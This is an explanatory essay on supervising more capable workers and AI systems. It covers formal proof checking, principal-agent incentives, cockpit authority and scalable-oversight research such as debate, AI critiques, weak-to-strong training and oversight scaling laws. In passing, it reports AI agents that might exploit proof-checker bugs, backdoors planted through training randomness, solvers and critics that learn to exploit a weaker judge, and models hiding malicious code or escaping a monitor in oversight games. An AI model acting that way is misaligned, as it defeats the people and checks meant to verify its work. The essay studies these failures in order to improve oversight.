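The kernel might contain a mistake that lets a false proof through. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and some people worried that an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen an agent do this unless someone asked it to. Lean now comes with four additional checkers, so a false proof would usually have to get past several programs with different faults. Anthropic's Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under Breitner's supervision.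 Claude also wrote a proof that whatever con-leche accepts is consistent, provided that ordinary set theory is, and Lean's official kernel checked that proof. In November 2026, Alpöge published an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859, and mathematicians used con-leche to check it.

Lean has also caught errors in work by people. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. The company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote the proof in Lean in 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines of code. Most of the problems they found in the published arguments were minor, such as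 typing errors, but 34 were noteworthy. The most substantial concerned a key step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook's *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) explains that the theorem is true but its proof was wrong. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues describe avoiding the problem by another route.

Mathematicians as skilled at the task as anyone wrote those articles, and an error still got into print. This is evidence that being able to do the work is not enough for checking it, and that a checker with no understanding of the subject can be more reliable than an expert once someone has put the work into the right form. Until recently, putting a proof of this length into that form would have taken people many years.

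### Reading the statement

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, reports that around 45 percent of the manuscripts, but none of the three withdrawn, came with some Lean code. A complete Lean proof would have exposed the sign error, because the step containing it would have failed. However, three withdrawals in a day are weak evidence of how many errors remain in the roughly 400 manuscripts without code.

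Having Lean code does not settle the matter either, because the code may prove something other than what the paper claims. The Xena post gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so the theorem would be false if stated for all natural numbers, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone mistakenly required a, b and c to be greater than 0 and less than 1, no whole numbers would qualify, so the statement would be trivially true and Lean would accept a very short proof.

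Of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One of those papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said the code covered more, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that the code covered the conjecture. A person therefore has to compare the formal statement with the intended one. Szeider did this for the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and found that the Lean version correctly states the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound that is still enough.

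Reading a statement usually takes much less skill than finding its proof, but it does take some. Anyone competent in Lean would notice the zero in the Fermat example. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups is harder to check because it depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post says its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. The best evidence that they are right is that the proof works. A wrong definition would probably leave a real group off the list, making the theorem false, and a false theorem should have no proof. That is good evidence for a theorem that experts already believed and knew to be difficult. It would be weaker for a new result, because nobody could say whether an easy proof was suspicious.

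A correct proof may also teach its readers little. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) write in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that there now seems to be little doubt that OpenAI's solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow is correct, because of the Lean version. They add that the proof in ordinary language is mostly incomprehensible. Knowing that a result is correct may be enough for a supervisor who only has to accept or reject it, but a research director choosing the next project would want to know why it is true.

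### When the buyer does not know what to look for

A mathematician can at least write down what a proof should show. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher who rejects Christiano's view, thinks that in most work nobody can specify the desired result in this way. If he were choosing a fridge and an AI system gave him a formal proof that one model was best for him, he could not tell whether it was right. A proof checker would confirm every step but not the assumptions about his long-term values, and he does not understand those values well enough to recognise a false assumption himself.

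Wentworth thinks most things in his house are worse than they need to be because buyers don't know which features to pay attention to, so manufacturers have little reason to improve the ones buyers overlook. He expects a similar problem when people hand alignment research to AI systems. The research would look good to people who don't know what good research requires, and its faults would be in places they never thought to look.

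A commenter on Wentworth's essay replied that buyers don't need the best possible fridge. They have little time to decide, and a product that beats what they could have made themselves is a good result even if an expert could improve it. This seems right for fridges, where an overlooked fault loses the buyer some money or convenience, but it is much less reassuring for a dam. Leike's example of nutritional supplements shows that he and Wentworth agree about what happens when buyers can't evaluate a product. They disagree about how often buyers are in that position, and neither has counted the cases.

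A supervisor can also refuse work that is hard to check. It is easy to write a computer program that eventually stops, but no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will. A reviewer does not need such a method, because she can reject any program that does not obviously stop and ask for a simpler one. This works well if the worker is honest, but a worker who wants to deceive her can write a program that only looks simple. Leike accepted that deliberate deception makes evaluation harder. For example, he mentioned that a malicious system could plant a hidden flaw in an AI model by manipulating only the random numbers used to train it. A reviewer who didn't know this trick would find nothing wrong in the training code.

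### A legal brief, a business strategy and a code change

Checking is easiest when there is a clear standard for good work, the checker can see the reasoning, and mistakes show up quickly. A complete proof in the proof assistant Lean meets all three conditions once someone has confirmed that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, but most professional work meets them only in part.

A legal brief sets out its reasoning on the page, so an assistant with little legal training can look up each case it cites, confirm that the case exists and compare the quotations with the original. Deciding whether a case really supports the argument takes more training. Noticing that the brief leaves out an important ruling for the other side is harder still, because nothing on the page points to it. Opposing lawyers have a strong reason to find the omission, but only after the brief is filed.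 The court's decision may come months later, and it may not show whether the brief was good, since a good brief can lose because the facts are against the client. An assistant can therefore reject some bad briefs, but would need something close to a lawyer's knowledge to approve a good one.

A business strategy is much harder to check. Suppose a retailer's managers propose to open 40 shops abroad. The directors can check the arithmetic and ask whether the sales forecast fits the number of customers nearby. But they may disagree about whether to judge the plan by profit in three years or market share in ten, and the plan relies on guesses about competitors. If the shops lose money, the cause could be the plan, the local managers or a recession. Judging the retailer's plan takes nearly the same knowledge as making it. Wentworth describes a similar difficulty with a product that works only if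 all 100 workers do their parts correctly. When it fails, a worker may not be able to tell whether his own part was at fault. The retailer's directors could approve two shops first and judge the results before committing to the other 38.

A large code change looks like the easiest of these to check. Suppose a programmer rewrites 20,000 lines of a payment system. The reviewer can read all the code, and automatic tests can show within minutes whether it handles ordinary payments correctly. If the tests fail, someone who could not have written the change can still reject it. But tests cover only the cases someone thought of, and a thief could exploit a single case they missed. Mathematical proof could cover every case, but Wentworth objects that stating exactly what the code should do can take as much work as writing the code. AI systems have made formal proofs much easier to produce since he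 wrote that, as Taylor's experience with his own papers suggests, but someone still has to decide what "secure" means for this system and confirm that the formal specification matches that definition.

Running the code may also be unsafe if the reviewer suspects that its author is malicious. Leike thought rewriting a program from scratch could then be easier than finding a flaw hidden in it. A specific report of a flaw is much easier to judge. If someone reports that a negative payment lets a customer withdraw other people's money, the reviewer can try it on an isolated copy of the system. Confirming the report takes little skill, but without one she still doesn't know whether the code is safe.

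## The case that authority and incentives matter more than skill

People who think authority and incentives matter more than skill believe that most supervisors of experts do not need to understand the work, as long as they can reward good work and can stop the work or replace the worker when it goes badly. For example, a company that cannot tell whether its payment system is safe can offer a reward to anyone who finds a way to steal from it, because its staff can easily test a flaw once someone reports it.

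### How less skilled people supervise experts

Directors who have never run a factory oversee a chief executive who has, and the chief executive oversees lawyers, chemists and accountants. Government ministers direct officials who have spent decades on one subject. In the early twentieth century, the sociologist Max Weber compared a politician facing trained officials to a dilettante facing experts. He meant this partly as a warning, because he thought officials kept their knowledge secret to protect their advantage. A surgical patient is in an even weaker position because she is usually unconscious during the operation.

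Economists call these principal-agent problems. The principal wants something done, and the agent who does it knows more than she does, either about the task or about how much care he is taking. His aims also differ somewhat from hers. Economists study how she can arrange matters so that the agent, while pursuing his own interests, does roughly what she would want if she knew what he knows.

Supervisors who can't judge the work themselves can tie pay to results. An insurer can pay a hospital a fixed sum for each hip replacement, which makes the hospital bear the cost of treating any infection it causes. The patient can ask a second surgeon, who gains nothing from the operation, whether she needs it. If it goes wrong, she can sue, which gives the hospital a reason to check on surgeons she couldn't check herself. Directors can dismiss a chief executive without knowing what they would have done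 in his place. All of this depends on somebody finding out about failures, so governments require firms in some industries to report accidents.

Most of these tools still rely on someone's skill. A court hearing a malpractice claim against a surgeon listens to other surgeons, and directors pay outside accountants to examine the company's books. Pay tied to results relies less on skill, but it can reward the wrong thing. A surgeon whose pay depends on patients' survival rate can earn more by turning away the sickest.

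### A fine and an audit

Suppose a contractor saves $2,000 on each job by skipping a safety inspection. The client audits 5 percent of finished jobs at random and fines the contractor $50,000 for every skipped inspection it finds. If the auditor is always right, skipping an inspection costs the contractor an average of 0.05 × $50,000 = $2,500, which is more than it saves. The client can therefore make skipping inspections unprofitable without knowing anything about the work or checking the other 95 percent of jobs.

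A less skilled auditor might catch 80 percent of the careless jobs but also wrongly condemn 20 percent of the careful ones. A careless contractor then expects fines of $2,000 a job, while a careful one expects $500. The difference is only $1,500, so carelessness pays. In general, the contractor has a reason to be careful only if

p × (d − e) × F > c,

where p is the chance of an audit, F is the fine, c is the saving from carelessness, and d and e are the shares of careless and careful jobs that the auditor condemns. Auditing 7 percent of jobs would restore the incentive, since 0.07 × 0.6 × $50,000 = $2,100.

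The client can therefore use its authority to make up for a mediocre auditor, by ordering more audits or setting bigger fines. But if the auditor condemns good and bad work equally often, d − e is zero and no fine is large enough. Fines are also limited by what the contractor can pay. A contractor with only $30,000 to lose cannot pay $50,000, so the client would have to audit more than one job in 15 even with a perfect auditor.

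### First officers and captains

Airline cockpits provide some evidence of what happens when a supervisor has the skill to notice an error but lacks authority. The captain commands the first officer, but on each flight one of them flies while the other monitors, and they usually take turns. When the captain flies, the junior pilot supervises the senior one. In 1977, two Boeing 747s collided on a runway in Tenerife, killing 583 people, after one of the captains dismissed his crew's concerns.

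The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) studied 37 major accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the crew's actions had played a part. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1994) reports that the captain was flying in more than 80 percent of them, compared with about half of ordinary flights. The board would not draw a conclusion from that figure alone. Of the 302 errors investigators identified, 70 were failures to monitor or challenge someone else's mistake, and first officers made 54 of those 70, according to the full study, NTSB (1994).

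Crews made 51 bad tactical decisions, such as ignoring a warning, and 28 of these went unchallenged. Twenty of the 28 were failures to act, such as not abandoning an unstable approach. The NTSB thought that a first officer could easily point out that the captain had forgotten to switch on a transponder, because the mistake is indisputable. Telling the captain to abandon a landing, however, questions his judgement. There is also no obvious moment to say it, so the first officer may wait and hope that the captain notices.

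Inexperience and workload are possible explanations besides lack of authority. In 53 percent of the accidents for which the board had data, the first officer was in the first year of the job and may not have recognised the mistake. The captain also has more to think about while flying. A research review described by the Flight Safety Foundation attributes the effect of crew roles to a combination of workload, relative expertise and status.

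A simulator experiment by Behrend and Dehais separates status from expertise somewhat better. *Effects of Flight Crew Role Assignment on Aviation Accidents and Incidents* (Becker and Ayton, 2024) describes how 62 commercial pilots approached a runway in a tailwind that required them to abandon the landing under company procedures. Only about half did. Captains and first officers did not differ significantly among the pilots who were flying, but among those who were monitoring, significantly more captains than first officers called off the landing. If the first officers had simply known less, they would probably have done worse at the controls too.

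Crew members also say they hold back. Bienefeld and Grote (2012), in *Silence That May Kill*, surveyed 1,751 cockpit and cabin crew and found that they had stayed silent in half of the episodes when they might have spoken up. Silence was most common among first officers and among pursers, who lead the cabin crew. Their reasons included fear of punishment and of damaging working relationships.

### What crew training changed

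In the early 1980s airlines began to teach crew resource management, which trains juniors to speak up and captains to listen. It became mandatory for all pilots in 1995. The NTSB had wanted simulator sessions in which the flying pilot makes a deliberate mistake so that the other pilot can practise objecting. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the first officer's training before a 2009 accident had included no role-playing, and that the board again thought pilots need to practise being assertive, even if they know they should be.

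The training seems to change how crews behave. *Crew Resource Management Training Effectiveness*, a meta-analysis of 16 evaluations, found large effects on attitudes and behaviour. Its effect on accidents is much harder to establish. *Pilot Error in Air Carrier Mishaps* (Baker, Qiang and colleagues, 2008) examined 558 reports on US airlines from 1983 to 2002. The aviation news site AVweb reports that mishaps due to poor crew communication fell by 68 percent, although the overall mishap rate hardly changed. Equipment and procedures also improved in those years, so training may explain only part of the decline. *An evaluation of the effectiveness of the crew resource management programme* (O'Connor, Jones and colleagues, 2012) looked at naval aviation from 1997 to 2007 and found little evidence that the training had affected the mishap rate.

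Becker and Ayton analysed 841 accidents and serious incidents worldwide between 2000 and 2020. Significantly more of them still happened with the captain flying, and that share grew over the period. They interpret this as evidence that the training fails to prevent bad teamwork. That conclusion seems too strong, because training could have halved the number of accidents whichever pilot was flying without changing the imbalance. They do show that the imbalance outlasted the main reform meant to remove it.

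At least one airline changed the roles instead. By 1992 a major European carrier had the first officer fly from the start of the descent to the height at which the crew must decide whether to land, which left the captain free to monitor. The pilot monitoring is then the one with the authority to intervene, but usually also the one with more experience, so even a clear fall in accidents would not show whether authority or experience had mattered.

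### A safety lead in a team of AI agents

Researchers can hold skill constant by studying AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on their own. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same job either to one agent or to a team of nine, made up of a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Any patient with sepsis whom the program missed would die. The agents had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but the data made it impossible to do both. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the finished program caught.

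Teams usually did worse than single agents. The gap was 59 percentage points for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, and about 35 for two others, but only 1 and 5 points for the remaining two. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to fix the problem once they found it. Each agent had a module to write, but none was responsible for the safety of the whole program.

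The experimenters then had the project manager name one coder as safety lead, responsible for the whole system and free to change any file. Across the five models, this raised the safety score by an average of 26 points over the ordinary team, slightly more than the 24 points by which a single agent beat that team. When the manager also wrote a document setting out the safety requirements, the gain rose to 32 points. Changes in testing, discovery and fixing accounted for about three quarters of the safety lead's effect.

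The safety lead was no more skilled than the other coders, so skill cannot explain the improvement. Permission to intervene cannot fully explain it either. In another version, the experimenters told every coder that it was personally responsible for safety and should fix any problem anywhere, and this did not reliably close the gap. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close it either, even with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. The improvement seems to have come from giving the job to one agent in particular.

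However, the safety lead had uneven effects on two of the models. In a second task, which involved a program for recommending news articles, it helped only inconsistently without the document. All five models were versions of Anthropic's Claude. Nobody rewarded or punished the safety lead, so the experiment supports the claim about authority but does not test the claim about incentives.

### Bosses who know the work

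Even so, a more skilled supervisor might do better still, as some evidence from human organisations suggests. In *Physician-leaders and hospital performance*, Goodall (2011) traced the careers of the chief executives of the 100 top-ranked US hospitals in each of three specialties. Hospitals run by doctors scored 8 to 9 points higher on a 100-point quality index than those run by other managers, a difference of about two thirds of a standard deviation. In cancer care, they averaged 31.6 points against 23.6.

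Goodall points out that the best hospitals may seek out doctors to lead them, so this does not show that doctors run hospitals better. The index also includes a survey of doctors about each hospital's reputation, and they may favor hospitals run by doctors. Still, the hospitals with the widest choice of candidates chose doctors unusually often, which would be hard to explain if medical knowledge were of no use to a chief executive who can hire medical advisers.

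*Boss Competence and Worker Well-being* (Artz, Goodall and Oswald, 2017) reports a survey in which about 1,600 workers in Britain said whether their supervisor could do the worker's job if the worker was away. Those who answered "very true" were about 0.4 points more satisfied with their jobs, on a seven-point scale, than those who answered "not true at all". In the paper's American data, people who stayed in the same job became more satisfied when their rating of their supervisor's competence rose. This makes it less likely that the link exists only because cheerful people rate everything highly.

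The British survey also asked whether supervisors knew their own jobs well, and this mattered more. When Artz and colleagues analyzed both answers together, the effect of being able to do the worker's job fell by more than half, while the effect of knowing one's own job barely changed. The survey therefore better supports the idea that supervising is a skill in itself than the idea that supervisors must be able to do the work. Job satisfaction is also a poor measure of supervision, since workers might like a boss who never notices mistakes.

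Artz and colleagues suggest that an expert boss knows enough about the work and the worker to propose an arrangement that suits both boss and worker better. A boss who doesn't understand the work can see what the worker does and react to it, but each then ignores the harm their choices do to the other. Artz and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, though, a fine and an audit could stop careless work without revealing a better way to do it.

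### Punishing a machine and punishing a firm

The main objection to relying on incentives is that automated systems often fail to meet the conditions that incentives require. Someone must be able to observe the outcome, any harm must be small enough to repair or pay for, and the agent must respond to the penalty.

A bank that lets a program approve loans will learn within a few years which borrowers default, but the owner of a dam may wait a century to learn whether its spillway is big enough. A program is easier to observe than a person in one respect, because engineers can run it on thousands of test cases and record everything it does. But the firm that operates the program usually holds the records, so a regulator who wants to see them has to make the firm worse off for hiding an accident than for reporting it.

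A fine can't reverse a death, but the threat of a fine may prevent deaths, and only if the firm has enough to lose. A firm worth $1 billion whose system could do $20 billion of damage can lose at most a twentieth of that amount, so it may run risks that it would refuse if it had to pay for all the damage. The system itself owns nothing and can't compensate anybody. Governments can require firms to carry insurance or to get approval before the system is used.

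A fine also has no effect on a program that controls a valve. Developers do train AI systems with rewards and penalties, which is a little like paying by results and has the same weakness. The system may learn to score well on the measure without doing what the developers wanted. The threat of a shutdown may not affect an AI agent as the threat of dismissal affects an employee. The agents that Srinivasan and colleagues studied behaved differently once one of them had a clear responsibility, without any reward. On that evidence, assigning authority may carry over to AI agents more easily than sanctions do.

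Punishing the firm can work even if the regulator doesn't know which change would make a system safer, as long as someone at the firm can find out. Firms respond to fines, lawsuits and the loss of a licence, and they can hire people who understand their systems. But if a firm's own inspectors cannot tell good output from bad, d − e is close to zero inside the firm as well. Liability cannot supply the missing knowledge, though it might still lead the firm to use the system less or withdraw it.

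### The overseer who takes the blame

A firm may also deflect the penalty onto an employee. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that this often happens to people who work beside automated systems. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In her account, the human operator similarly absorbs the moral and legal blame, but this protects the technology and the people behind it. One of her examples is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the system and take over in an emergency, faced possible charges of vehicular manslaughter.

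Another of her examples is the accident at Three Mile Island. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generators, so the operators used another reading, which was misleading. Managers had known about the problem with clogged filters that started the accident but had kept the reactor running. Yet a *Los Angeles Times* headline two weeks later read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but she objects that attention focused on them rather than on the designers, managers and regulators who had shaped their choices.

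Punishing an overseer who could not have seen the problem, or could not have stopped it, is unfair and makes nobody safer, because a penalty makes someone more careful only if more care would have changed the result. It also relieves the pressure on the people who could have redesigned the control room. Someone who believes in incentives can accept this and conclude that liability should fall on whoever had the power to change the design or staffing, and that operators should be able to stop the machine without risking their jobs. Those changes would have helped a first officer who was afraid to contradict the captain. They would not have been enough at Three Mile Island, where the operators had the authority to override the automatic safety system and used it to shut off the emergency pumps because they thought the reactor had too much water.

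## The case that machines can make up a supervisor's missing skill

Some researchers hope that machines can supply the kind of understanding that the operators at Three Mile Island lacked, for example by pointing out errors that a supervisor would miss. AI researchers call this work scalable oversight. Its methods are meant to let a weaker supervisor, either a person or a smaller AI model, reliably judge a more capable AI system.

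### A cleaning robot and an exam

Dario Amodei and colleagues described the problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with the example of a robot that cleans an office. Ideally, the user would spend a few hours inspecting each result and then rate it. Nobody has time to do that for every training example, so the trainers use quicker signals, such as whether any dirt is visible, and the robot may learn to sweep the dirt under a rug. They suggested, as one remedy, inspecting a small share of the work thoroughly and letting the robot learn which quick signals predict the outcome of a thorough inspection. The original problem was a shortage of time to check more than a shortage of skill, since the user knows what a clean office looks like.

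Skill became central later, when Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, defined scalable oversight as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task needs. To study this before such systems existed, they adapted sandwiching, a design Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The experimenters pick a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the experts then mark the results.

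Bowman and colleagues simplified this by using answer keys instead of experts and only letting people chat with the model. One test used exam questions, many of which required specialist knowledge. The other asked about a story of around 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit. People helped by the model scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they had scored unaided. But the results come from only four people per test, because the experimenters left out a fifth person in each who beat the model unaided. An educated reader could also have answered the story questions after half an hour of reading, so that test limited people's time rather than their skill. The exam is therefore better evidence that a model can make up for missing knowledge.

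### Critiques written by AI

A person chatting with a model has to think of the right questions. A model can instead list the faults in a piece of work, so that the supervisor only has to check each one, as with the reported flaw in the payment system. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes earlier studies in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and AI-written code, although the critics sometimes reported faults that did not exist. Larger models produced work that was harder to criticise, but they were also better critics.

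If a critique is too hard to judge, another model can criticise the critique. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 32 graduates, using mathematics and English questions that were too hard for most of them. On their own, they got 44 percent of the mathematics questions right. This rose to 69 percent when they saw two answers from a large AI model, with its working. Adding two AI critiques of those answers raised it to 70 percent, but adding two critiques of the critiques lowered it to 66 percent. The model's own answers were right 63 percent of the time, so people improved on it, but nearly all of their gain came from seeing the answers. Critiques helped more in the English test, which used a smaller model. There they raised people's accuracy from 59 to 67 percent, and adding critiques of the critiques again lowered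 it, to 64 percent.

Elasky and colleagues studied when a critique helps an AI judge. A stronger model wrote a program or solved a logic puzzle. The same model, in a separate role as critic, then assessed whether the solution was right and explained why, and a weaker model gave the final verdict. They compared this with a judge that received only a defense of the solution from its author. In three of five model pairings, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong ones. In the other two, the critic made no difference.

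In the pairings where the critic helped, it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested what it said. In the pairings where it did not help, the two were about equally good, and the judge checked much less once it had a critic's opinion to repeat. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation makes sense, because a critic that knows no more than the judge has little to add, and a judge that simply believes the critic is no longer supervising. The critic can therefore supply some of the missing skill, but the judge still needs enough skill to test the criticism.

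### Debate before a weaker judge

A critic might be wrong or dishonest, so it seems natural to let the other side respond. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training two equally capable AI systems to argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge, and rewarding the one that convinces the judge.

Suppose two systems debate whether a bridge design is safe. The case for safety relies on ten analyses, each with ten calculations of ten steps, so a judge would have to check 1,000 steps to verify it all. Instead, the opponent picks the analysis it disputes, then a calculation within it, then a single step, and the judge checks only that step. An honest opponent can lead the judge to the mistake if the design is unsafe, and any step the opponent picks will hold up if the design is safe, so honesty should be the winning strategy. With ideal debaters, a judge with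 limited time could settle the same very large class of questions as an interactive proof can.

This argument depends on the honest debater finding the faulty step and the judge recognising it. A dishonest debater might offer an argument so tangled that the honest debater knows the conclusion is false but can't find the mistake. Elasky and colleagues explain that theorists have designed versions of debate to prevent this, including one from 2025. Theorists have also designed versions in which an honest debater needs only modest computation, even if its opponent has vastly more. But if the judge makes the same kind of mistake every time, a dishonest debater can learn to exploit it.

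Early experiments overstated the benefit of debate. They usually compared it with a single adviser, called a consultant, whom the experimenters assigned to argue for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing such a consultant. In many of these, the judge answered questions about a text that only the debaters could read. Elasky and colleagues point out that debate had less of an advantage when the judge could read the text too, so some of the benefit probably came from debaters quoting the relevant passage.

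Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people who had no expertise in the topics and no hidden text to rely on. Each person chose between two statements about a subject such as supersonic aircraft, read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while hearing a single consultant did not improve it. They started below the 50 percent expected from guessing partly because the experimenters had led about half of them to hold a false belief about the topic. The debates corrected some of those beliefs, but people were still wrong more than four times in ten. Groups that combined their answers in a weighted vote reached 65.3 percent.

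Results for weaker AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though the fall may have been due to chance. Debate's competitive format may be a problem for some judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes an alternative in which two advisers work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. This method beat debate by about 6 percent for the weakest judges but did slightly worse for stronger ones.

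These experiments used debate to settle individual questions, but Irving and his co-authors had proposed it for training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, using only a weaker Gemini model's verdicts as the reward. When the judge saw only the solutions, it approved more and more of them while fewer and fewer were correct, because the solver was learning what convinced the judge. When a critic was rewarded for persuading the judge that a solution was wrong, the verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without the critic and 77.3 percent when the reward came from an answer key. Debate therefore recovered about 45 percent of the accuracy lost by relying on a fallible judge instead of the answer key.

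The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs it swayed the judge by writing longer and longer critiques, and soon won almost every time. Limiting critiques to 150 words solved this, but also kept the critic from explaining complicated objections. Kenton and colleagues think that without a restriction like this, debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge. Still, this is better evidence for debate than the question-answering experiments, because the judge withstood a model that was training against it and had become better than the judge at the task.

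### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Weak-to-strong training gives the supervisor no help. The supervisor, a small model, labels thousands of examples, for example by marking film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, and a larger model learns from those labels, including the mistakes. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI found that the larger model often became more accurate than the small one.

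If the teacher mislabels a fifth of the reviews at random, the student can't predict which ones, so the easiest pattern to learn is the one behind the correct labels. But if the teacher gets every sarcastic review wrong, the student can learn that mistake as easily as anything else.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, repeated the procedure with 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks. On average, the larger models began at 75.1 percent accuracy and their teachers at 79.2 percent. After learning from the teachers' labels, the larger models reached 82.5 percent, about 3 points above their teachers but about 4 points below the 86.3 percent they would have reached with correct labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a method for closing this gap by learning which of the teacher's labels to trust, and calls the result "near-lossless"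 in its subtitle.

The usual explanation is that training on weak labels draws out knowledge the strong model already has, and *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives a mathematical account of this. Goel and colleagues found that strong students also acquire knowledge that only the weak teacher had. On questions that the teacher answered correctly but a student trained on correct labels got wrong, students trained on the teacher's labels got 42 percent right. Students gained more from teachers whose mistakes differed from their own.

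Weak-to-strong training may produce a better model, but the person whose labels trained it is no better at telling which of its answers are right. People's mistakes are also often systematic. If labellers consistently prefer confident research reports, a model trained on their labels may learn to sound confident.

### Chains of supervisors

A person who can't supervise a very capable model might manage a slightly more capable one, then use that model to supervise a better one, and so on. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how often such a chain would succeed. They treated supervision as a game between a guard and an opponent that tries to get past it, and rated the players with the Elo system from chess. If the guard's rating is E_G and the opponent's is E_H, the guard's chance of winning is

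p = 1/(1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

Equal ratings give the guard a 50 percent chance, and a guard 400 points behind wins one game in 11.

A model's skill at a particular game differs from its general ability. Engels and colleagues measured general ability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They assumed that a model's rating E at a game depends on its general rating g as follows:

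- if g is at most g₁, E = E₁;
- if g is between g₁ and g₂, E = E₁ + α(g − g₁);
- if g is at least g₂, E = E₂.

Below g₁, a model is too weak to play at all. Above g₂, more general ability doesn't help, as in noughts and crosses, where two players who never make a mistake always draw. Between g₁ and g₂, each point of general ability adds α points of skill at the game, so the line has slope α. Guards and opponents have separate lines.

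Engels and colleagues fitted these lines to four games. In the party game Mafia, the guards were villagers trying to identify a killer, and in debate, the guard was the judge. In the other two games, the guards were a model that inspected programs for hidden malicious functions and a monitor that tried to stop a simulated AI from escaping its developer. For a final opponent 400 points above the first guard in general ability, they estimated that oversight had a 51.7 percent chance of success in debate, 13.5 percent in Mafia, 10.0 percent in the program inspection and 9.4 percent in the escape game. These figures assume the best number of steps for each game, and they fall as the gap grows.

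Random guessing would be right in half of the debates, so 51.7 percent is barely better than chance. The trend in debate is more encouraging, since more capable judges did better while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In the program inspection, opponents improved faster than guards, mainly because stronger models more often wrote malicious functions that worked, though they were no better at hiding them.

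The reason for using several steps is easiest to see when one point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game for both sides. Suppose the final opponent is 400 points ahead of the first guard in general ability but has the same rating at the game. A guard would then be 400 points ahead of an opponent of equal general ability. If the chain has n equal steps, each guard faces an opponent that is 400/n points more capable, so its lead shrinks to 400 − 400/n. Every step has to succeed, so the chance for the whole chain is

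P(n) = [1/(1 + 10^(−(1 − 1/n)))]^n.

| Steps | Guard's lead at each step | Success at each step | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 200 points | 76.0% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 267 points | 82.3% | 55.7% |
| 4 | 300 points | 84.9% | 52.0% |

A second step helps because it gives each guard a lead of 200 points, which more than makes up for having to win twice. A fourth step adds only 33 points to the lead, and it also adds another chance to fail. The lead never reaches 400 points, however many steps there are, so a guard loses at least one game in 11 on average, and a chain of ten steps succeeds only about 31 percent of the time.

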